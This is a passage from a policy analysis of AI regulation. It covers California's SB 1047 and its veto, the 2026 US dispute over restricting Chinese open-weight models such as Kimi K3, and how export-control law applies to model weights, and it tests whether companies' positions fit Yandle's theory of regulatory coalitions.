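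Later amendments settled the question. The final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training and shutting off the covered model "controlled by a developer" and all derivatives the developer controlled. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so Meta would have had to be able to switch off a covered Llama model on its own servers, but not a copy that somebody else had downloaded. The bill separately required companies that run large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines.

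The amendments left developers with some duties that depended on what other people might do with their models. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm. Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, and removing safeguards usually costs far less. But the developer's tests also had to assess "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, so a developer couldn't have ignored cheap changes.

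The bill set the same standard for open and closed models, but it was harder to meet with open weights. A model with no dangerous abilities would have needed little more than testing and paperwork, but openly releasing one that could help build a biological weapon would have been very difficult. The developer of a closed model could point to its monitoring and its refusals, while an open developer would have had to assume that users would remove the refusals. The open developer would therefore have needed to show that the model itself lacked the ability, perhaps because its training data had been filtered.

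Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) objected to this kind of responsibility in a joint letter on 8 August. They wrote that the developer of a word processor can't give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak, because a word processor adds nothing to a criminal's abilities and the bill counted only harms that a model caused or materially enabled. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance made the more practical request that developers' obligations be limited to cases where they have control. The legislature applied this limit to shutdowns and incident reports but not to the assessment before release, where it would have exempted open developers from considering the main risk of open weights.

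### Liability

The attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the law. If the violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which could be much larger after a catastrophe, and a court order before any harm had occurred.

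To decide whether a developer was liable for what people did with its model, a court would have asked whether it had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This resembles the marginal-risk test, except that other covered models didn't count as "elsewhere", so Meta couldn't have defended itself by showing that GPT or Claude would have given the same answer.

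Liability could still have discouraged publication, because a developer can't predict every use of its model. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that critics worried Meta would stop publishing its models, hurting start-ups that couldn't afford to train their own.

Some of the other objections led to changes. Wiener's opponents had complained that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" of safety and certify the risks under penalty of perjury. The final bill required reasonable care and a signed statement, with no mention of perjury. A proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division became a nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community.

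### Who supported and opposed the bill

Two closed-model companies took different positions on the bill on the same day. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain. It had earlier offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, and judged the result halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It liked the requirement to publish a safety protocol, which some developers still didn't have. It remained worried about the auditing rules and the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred.

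OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle risks from chemical and biological weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also said the federal government should decide the balance between open and closed models, because the question involved export controls and investment rules. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving state bodies responsibility for weapons risks, but most of the letter's arguments would apply to any state law on frontier models.

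Meta's objection concerned its business more directly. In a June letter, it said the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Markup (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta, so one of the outlets may have confused the letters.

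Academics disagreed too. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Hinton, fellow AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety among the bill's supporters. Ng called the bill an attack on open source in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with a quote from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who had warned of dangers up to human extinction. Their open letter asked for whistleblower protections but didn't endorse the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, wrote on X in August that California should probably pass the bill.

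| Who | Interest in 2024 | Position | Main reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sold closed models | Opposed | Frontier AI needs federal rules | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Sold closed models | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Safety protocols and incentives to make them effective | Anthropic |
| Google | Sold closed models and published smaller open ones | Critical | Harm to AI development in California | The Markup |
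| Meta | Published Llama | Critical | Unrealistic duties for open developers | Washington Examiner |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Invested in start-ups and open-source developers | Opposed | Costs for start-ups; favours closed models | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Developed or hosted open-source software and models | Wanted major changes | Developers can't control users | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face |
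| Elon Musk | xAI had published one model and kept its newest closed | Supported | AI needs regulation like other risky products | Post on X, August 2024 |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | Supported | Risk of catastrophe | Engadget |
| Encode Justice | Campaign group | Co-sponsored the bill | Risk of catastrophe | Fortune |
| Hinton and Bengio | Academics | Supported | Risk of catastrophe | Engadget |
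| Ng | Academic and investor in AI start-ups | Opposed | Harm to open source and innovation | *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* |

### The veto

Both chambers passed the bill at the end of August. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California had already urged Newsom to veto it, and he did so on 29 September.

Newsom's (2024) veto message doesn't mention open weights, although they had been central to the debate. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules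 based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

These reasons only partly match those of the bill's opponents. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill would cover too many start-ups, while Newsom's worry about small models points towards covering more of them. His argument about high-risk settings is closer to the AI Alliance's wish to regulate applications. Regulating applications works well for a hospital or a bank, but someone who wants to build a weapon with a downloaded model won't register that use with a regulator.

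The message doesn't show how much the lobbying influenced him. California legislators later tried a milder bill. It required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### How well Yandle's theory explains the positions

The theory was right about most companies with a stake in open models. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face all criticised the bill. They would have done the same if they sincerely thought it would harm research, so their criticism doesn't establish their motives. The clearest evidence of coordination is also among the bill's opponents. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that the AI Alliance, a coalition that included Meta, IBM and many start-ups, campaigned openly against the bill. Mozilla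 and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, signed a joint letter with Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.

The theory explains the closed-model companies' positions less well. OpenAI opposed the bill and Google criticised it, even though open developers would have found it harder to satisfy and OpenAI already had a safety framework similar to the one it required. Anthropic moved towards support as the bill became less strict, although the amendments also removed the threat of a duty to shut down downloaded models. A company that mainly wanted to suppress open competitors would have been less pleased with those changes.

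OpenAI's position fits Yandle's theory if the bill would have cost OpenAI more than it would have gained from weaker competitors. That is plausible, because the duties and liability applied to its own models, while the leading American open model was still below the threshold. But the same reasoning applies to Anthropic, which sold the same kind of product, had less revenue to cover the costs and still leaned towards supporting the bill. Commercial interest can't easily explain that difference. The companies' views about risk, or about whether Congress would act in time, probably explain more of it. Anthropic wrote that it too would prefer federal rules in theory, but didn't expect Congress to pass them soon enough.

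The evidence on whether a rule needs both kinds of supporter is mixed. SB 1047 passed the legislature with strong support from safety groups and only a little from industry, so it got further than the theory predicts. Newsom then vetoed it, which fits the theory, but his stated reasons had little to do with who supported the bill.

OpenAI's position in 2024 also looks different from Altman's request for licences a year earlier. OpenAI could say that it had always wanted federal regulation, as it did in its letter. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI risked little by asking for a law that Congress was unlikely to pass. Either way, SB 1047 gave closed-model companies little opportunity to gain at their competitors' expense, because they would have had to follow the same rules. A restriction on open or foreign models alone would better test whether closed-model companies support regulation for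 competitive advantage, since it would barely burden them.

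## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

In July 2026 American officials considered limits that would have applied only to Chinese open-weight models. Such limits would have burdened OpenAI, Google and Anthropic very little and removed some of their cheapest competitors, so the episode is a better test of Yandle's theory than SB 1047 was. The companies' public positions went against the theory. OpenAI and Google signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed a ban. But the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese models. The administration adopted no general ban, though in November it limited Chinese developers' access to rented chips.

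### Kimi K3 and the first reports of a ban

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) notes that K3 ranked third on one general index of models, second on another and first on a leaderboard for web programming. But Moonshot said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models." British and American government testers reported on 23 July that K3 was well behind the best closed models at cyber attacks.

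Reports of a possible ban began on 20 July with Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Unnamed sources told Axios about four earlier attempts to limit Chinese models, all in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an official warning. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and Kimi K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new reason to try.

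One of the sources said that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Axios didn't name the laboratories, and "allies" could cover many people. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, had written on X the day before that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition."

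Later that week senior officials accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, wrote that the company had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. But Kratsios defended ordinary distillation as a vital part of open innovation. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), this distinction could let the administration act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

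OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been trained on GPT's outputs, and Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Uren still thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List.

The New York Times later reported that Bessent had spent weeks debating the options with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff (summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*). The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. These measures would have made it harder for Americans to use K3 and for Moonshot to deal with American companies, but none could have prevented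 Moonshot from publishing the model.

The White House preferred banning specific models to a blanket ban, according to the newspaper's reporting, as relayed in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Some commentators described broader plans than officials had reportedly discussed. Elly Rostoum, for example, wrote for the think tank CEPA that the White House had proposed banning Chinese open-weight models outright.

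### Two letters against restrictions

Start-ups organised first. On 22 July a new group, the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios on behalf of nearly 200 start-ups, The Next Web reported. Schnapper-Casteras's Atlantic Council commentary lists the signatories as Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, and 178 other founders and companies. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. They argued that a ban would act as a "tax on intelligence" for American start-ups, because foreign competitors could still use every model in the world.

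The signatories also cited a survey of founders in their network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. This is good evidence that open weights matter to start-ups, at least in that network. The survey doesn't show how many depended on Chinese models, because a founder who used Llama or gpt-oss would also count.

The larger companies' letter followed on 24 July. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. The version that Microsoft published makes three economic arguments:

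- Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on open models without training their own, and can save expensive frontier models for the problems that need them.
- Open weights create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model developers.
- Customers can keep control of their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and own the improvements they make.

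The signatories add that open weights help defenders against cyber attacks, which Anthropic disputes. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but think prohibition is the wrong response. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't explain when a restriction would stop being premature. On distillation, they want targeted legal action against unlawful extraction, without sweeping limits on the technique.

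The letter doesn't mention China or any Chinese model. It defends open weights in general, so a company could sign it and still want sanctions on Moonshot for distilling American models. The start-ups' letter specifically asked the government to keep Chinese models available.

Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* gives 25 signatories at the launch. There were 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and a version of the list from later in August has 273. Google and OpenAI didn't sign at first but joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. The later list also includes DoorDash, which uses Chinese models.

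Most of the signatories had an obvious commercial interest in cheap models. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, said Chinese models could apply "some price pressure". OpenAI's interest is less obvious, but Forlini (2026) suggests in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that it may have feared government control over which models companies can offer. OpenAI had worked closely with the government before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and two Anthropic models had just been forced off the market. If officials could ban Kimi on security grounds, they might find it easier to delay the next GPT, so a closed-model company could have a commercial reason to oppose even a ban that applied only to its competitors.

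### The reported lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic

According to the New York Times, OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security when they pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would convince the White House, and organised the opposing campaign through private messages, phone calls and video conferences. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and told the newspaper it was mostly about money.

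The newspaper relied on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. Their accounts are reasonable evidence that some lobbying took place, but some of these sources may have worked for the companies that opposed it. The newspaper is suing both OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The two companies were on opposite sides of this dispute, so the lawsuit gives the newspaper no clear reason to favour one account.

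OpenAI's public statements do not rule out some lobbying against Chinese companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework for evaluating new models. Brockman said he hadn't taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. He was speaking for himself, so colleagues may have discussed a ban, or OpenAI may have asked for something narrower.

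The official lobbying records don't settle the matter either. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million. Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $12.3 million, almost four times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. These totals include spending on unrelated subjects such as children's online safety. Anthropic disclosed lobbying the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments on subjects including export controls. Those offices were considering limits on Chinese models, but Anthropic also had an urgent reason to talk to them about the June order against its own models.

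Both companies were under heavy financial pressure. They were preparing to go public and needed to show that they could make money (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). If the reported lobbying took place, it supports Yandle's prediction that companies will back a rule that burdens their competitors more than themselves. Google fits the prediction less well. It also sells a closed flagship model, but it rents out other companies' models and publishes Gemma, and it reportedly worked against the restrictions.

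### What Anthropic said it wanted

Dario Amodei published his statement on 27 July, after Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

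Amodei writes on Anthropic's website that his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether the AI's weights are open, and the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese army and security services can use.

He also worries about cyber and biological attacks, and agrees that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse. But a rule that stops American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about that risk, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a strong objection to defending the ban as protection against misuse, but it doesn't address the House committees' concern about dependence.

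Amodei supports three other measures:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling and other ways round the controls.
2. It should deter industrial-scale distillation, whether or not the company responsible publishes its weights.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

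He admits that the third measure would work only if other countries, including China, took part. Otherwise an American law would delay American releases while attackers used a Chinese model that nobody had tested. He thinks some cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

This position is compatible with part of the New York Times report. Asking for sanctions against companies that distil Claude means asking for restrictions on Moonshot, even for someone who opposes a ban on open weights. The first two measures would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors, but they would affect Chinese developers of closed models too, and the third would apply to Anthropic itself. A company that wanted only to remove cheap open models from the American market would have had a simpler option in July, which Amodei publicly argued against.

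### What the government did by December

In its first formal decision after the letters, the administration did not restrict open models. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June had provided for voluntary government reviews of powerful new models, lasting up to 30 days before launch. On 3 August officials announced that they had finished the framework for these reviews, but they didn't publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can submit closed models for review, and a clause bars any interpretation of the framework that would restrict open models after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed more afraid of a "closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

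The framework didn't settle what to do about Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that officials were still negotiating this separately as "an access and procurement fight". In July one of Axios' sources had similarly expected slow pressure through government purchasing, threats and publicity. That was a better forecast than a ban. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by 15 October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the subject.

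A few days later, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order did not cover other Chinese developers. Reuters had reported in September that a government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

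In November, Reuters, citing three people, reported that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. The story, carried by Hindustan Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, describes the idea as a way to discourage the use of Chinese AI without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Airbnb, one of the companies it would affect, said it ran mostly American models and used its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

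The measure likely to affect Chinese developers most was a rule against using foreign data centres to get round US export controls. The Commerce Department released it on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule can also cover chips already in a data centre. Under guidance of 1 December, some operators must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue serving Chinese customers.

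The rule may delay the next Chinese open models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. Z.ai (Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was already behind schedule, and one source thought the restrictions could push the release into 2027. The rule had only just taken effect, so it probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

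Members of Congress have sought further restrictions. The House passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). On 20 November the chairmen of the two House committees published their report on Chinese models. Its 12 recommendations include banning the models from government systems and federal contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen also want to stop organisations from buying the models with federal cybersecurity grants. They did not ask for a general ban on private use, although *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they cautioned American companies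 against using the models.

### Who supported which measures

The table shows positions from July to December 2026, except the last row, which gives an earlier proposal by safety researchers. A dash means the cited statements don't address the measure.

| Who | Ban by country of origin | Chip controls | Action on distillation | Mandatory testing | No new limits on open weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
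| Trump administration | Considered several; barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Yes | Threatened sanctions | Voluntary reviews of closed models | Yes, in its August framework | Axios; Select Committee on the CCP |
| Chairmen of the two House committees | Yes, for federal systems and sensitive infrastructure | Yes | Yes | – | No | Yeni Safak; Uren |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter against prohibiting open weights; reportedly sought limits on Chinese models | – | Yes, through targeted laws | Wants a national framework for evaluation | Signed the letter | Axios; The Decoder |
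| Anthropic | No; reportedly sought limits on Chinese models | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all sufficiently capable models | No | Anthropic; The Decoder |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | Opposed prohibiting open weights | – | Yes, through targeted laws | – | Yes | Microsoft |
| Little Tech Association | No | – | – | – | Accepts targeted safeguards | The Next Web |
| Özcan and colleagues (2025) | – | – | – | Evidence that risks are manageable before release | No | *Beyond the Binary* |

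Security officials, closed-model companies and safety advocates agreed on some measures and disagreed on others. The House chairmen and Anthropic both supported chip controls and action on distillation, but disagreed about whether stopping American organisations from using Chinese models would improve security. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about testing. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and allowed the state to sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

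A ban on Chinese models and a testing rule would also cover different models. A complete ban would remove a small Chinese translation program but not a dangerous American model, while a testing rule would do the opposite. Kimi K3's success prompted the talk of a ban, but in the government's tests K3 never achieved the most serious kind of browser exploit. A cyber test that blocked only models with that ability would have allowed K3, though K3 might still have failed a biological test.

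Some proposals in Congress are also based on safety rather than trade. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Commerce Department impose emergency restrictions on a frontier model if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. That test would apply regardless of who developed the model.

Safety researchers such as Özcan and colleagues also base their case on a model's risks rather than its origin. On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published a separate petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures by early August. They asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried that competition and AI systems that do AI research would make progress too fast to control, which a ban on American use of Kimi would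 do little to prevent.

Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the petition. Axios reported that employees of Google DeepMind and Meta had signed too. At the time, their employers were defending open weights in the industry letter. Someone who wants slower progress at the frontier and free access to models well behind it can consistently support both the petition and the letter.

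### Why there was no general ban

The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that the administration changed course after the outcry from Silicon Valley and decided to focus on making American models more competitive. The timing fits, because the August framework spared open models less than two weeks after the industry letter. But the industry officials who spoke to the newspaper had an interest in showing that their campaign had worked. The four attempts in 2025 also failed without one, so opponents of regulation inside the government may have been enough to stop this attempt.

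Fear of Beijing's reaction may also be part of the explanation, but it probably wasn't decisive. Industry officials didn't expect hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, and the disclosure plan in November was partly an attempt to avoid angering Beijing. But the Commerce Department announced its chip rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi again.

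Slow administration may also have played a part. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that many people saw the small number of new Entity List entries as a sign that the Commerce Department's export control bureau was broadly unable to act. A committee from several departments must decide on each new entry. This could explain a delay of some months, but the bureau did issue a complicated chip rule in November.

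The chip rule and a ban would both have hurt Chinese developers and irritated Beijing, but a ban would also have taken cheap models away from American companies. Domestic opposition is therefore the most plausible reason why the administration accepted the chip rule and not a ban. But companies that rent out or sell advanced chips also disliked the chip rule, which weakens the comparison. Huang, who had led the July campaign, resigned from Nvidia the week before the rule came out, after facing scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a company under investigation for possible chip smuggling. The administration may have acted in November partly because Nvidia had less influence by then.

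There is therefore moderately good evidence that opposition from American companies and from officials who dislike regulation helped prevent a ban. The evidence is much too weak to show which mattered more, or whether the administration would have imposed a ban without the letters. It comes mostly from unnamed people describing private conversations, and the administration never formally proposed a general ban, so it never had to explain withdrawing one.

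## The legal tools that can reach published weights

When American officials considered limits on Chinese models in July 2026, they had several legal powers, but Congress had written none of them with published weights in mind. Each power covers a specific kind of transaction, such as sending technology abroad, paying a foreign company or selling to the government. Someone who downloads a free file from a public website may not be doing any of these.

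### Export controls and published technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology to particular countries or organisations, or for particular uses. Revealing controlled technology to a company's foreign employee in the United States can also count as an export.

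The regulations don't cover published technology or software. Material counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. A developer that sends unpublished weights to a laboratory in Shanghai is exporting them and may need a licence. If it posts the same weights on Hugging Face, the regulations no longer apply to them, even though the laboratory can download them there. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers weights released under terms that limit redistribution, because it depends on people being free to share the material.

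This exclusion makes sense for a physics paper that is already in libraries, but less so for weights just before their release, when nobody outside the company has them. BIS could narrow the exclusion by regulation, as it has for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine make a gun. A similar exception for powerful weights would bind American developers and probably Hugging Face, but not Moonshot if it posted its files on a Chinese server. It also couldn't stop an American from downloading those files, because that would be an import, not an export.

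### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) tightened chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The new category, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. SB 1047 had used the same threshold. Exporters would have needed a licence for any destination, and BIS would have refused applications by default, LexBlog reports.

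BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies that helping a company based outside a short list of countries to train such a model was a "red flag". The finished weights could easily end up somewhere that required a licence, and the cloud company might then share responsibility for the violation.

Published weights were exempt from the export controls. A developer would have needed permission to send a powerful model to one customer in India, but not to publish its weights for anyone to download. Few companies would give away their most valuable product just to avoid applying for permission, so the exemption is less absurd than it looks. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, defended leaving open models out of export controls, arguing that such controls would be easy to evade and could disrupt innovation and reduce American influence.

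Commerce never enforced the rule but did not repeal it until November 2026, so some accounts say it abandoned the rule in May 2025 and others say it rescinded the rule in November 2026. The rule took effect in January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce had told GAO that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished repealing it.

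The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, when the chip rule described earlier appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of regulations, as 91 FR 74970 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule keeps a few of the old provisions on chips but removes 4E091. It also removes a provision that extended the control to some weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The American control list therefore no longer has a category for model weights, open or closed.

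### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The June 2026 order to Anthropic was instead an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not mention. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it on 12 June. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as a separate Just Security article explains. This one required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the two models.

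Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both uses were new, because Commerce had not previously treated a model itself as a controlled item or access to it as an export.

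The main legal objection is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers, while the weights stay on the servers. Under the regulations, technology is exported when someone sends it abroad or "releases" it to a foreign person, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that BIS has said potential access is not a release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes advice BIS had given cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology.

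The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a weapon component. This would get round the problem, because the user certainly receives the answer. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the models but no particular outputs, and didn't say which controlled items the outputs could help to develop. Rozenshtein's theory also seems to justify only a much narrower order, under which Commerce could stop a foreigner from getting instructions for making a controlled item but not from getting help with ordinary tasks such as writing a cover letter.

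In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) worries about how Commerce acted as well as the legal theory. If officials act by private letter, each decision becomes a precedent, and the precedents can add up to a rule that nobody had a chance to comment on. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that no other departments had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic called the order a possible misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, 2026).

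On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he withdrew the licence requirement for both models without settling the legal question.

Even if Commerce's theory is right, it doesn't help much with published models, because it applies only to items the regulations cover. Kimi's weights are public, so a hosting company that rents out Kimi has a strong argument that the weights are exempt. A letter to an American developer shortly before a planned release would be a harder case, because the weights would still be unpublished and Commerce could say that posting them would export them to every country at once. The developer would reply that the regulations let people publish without asking permission. Either could be right, but a company that depends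 on the government's goodwill might well delay the release rather than challenge the letter.

### Controlling the chips

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work on open models if they act at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint, since a developer needs many of them before it has any weights to publish. The November rule applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

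Like the June order, this rule restricts a service, which gives it a similar legal weakness. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress to control remote access. BIS issued the rule while the bill was still a proposal. But BIS has a stronger legal case here than with Anthropic, because chips are physical goods that the regulations plainly cover, and it can attach conditions to their export. The rule can slow the development of the next Kimi but doesn't affect copies of the current one.

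### The Entity List

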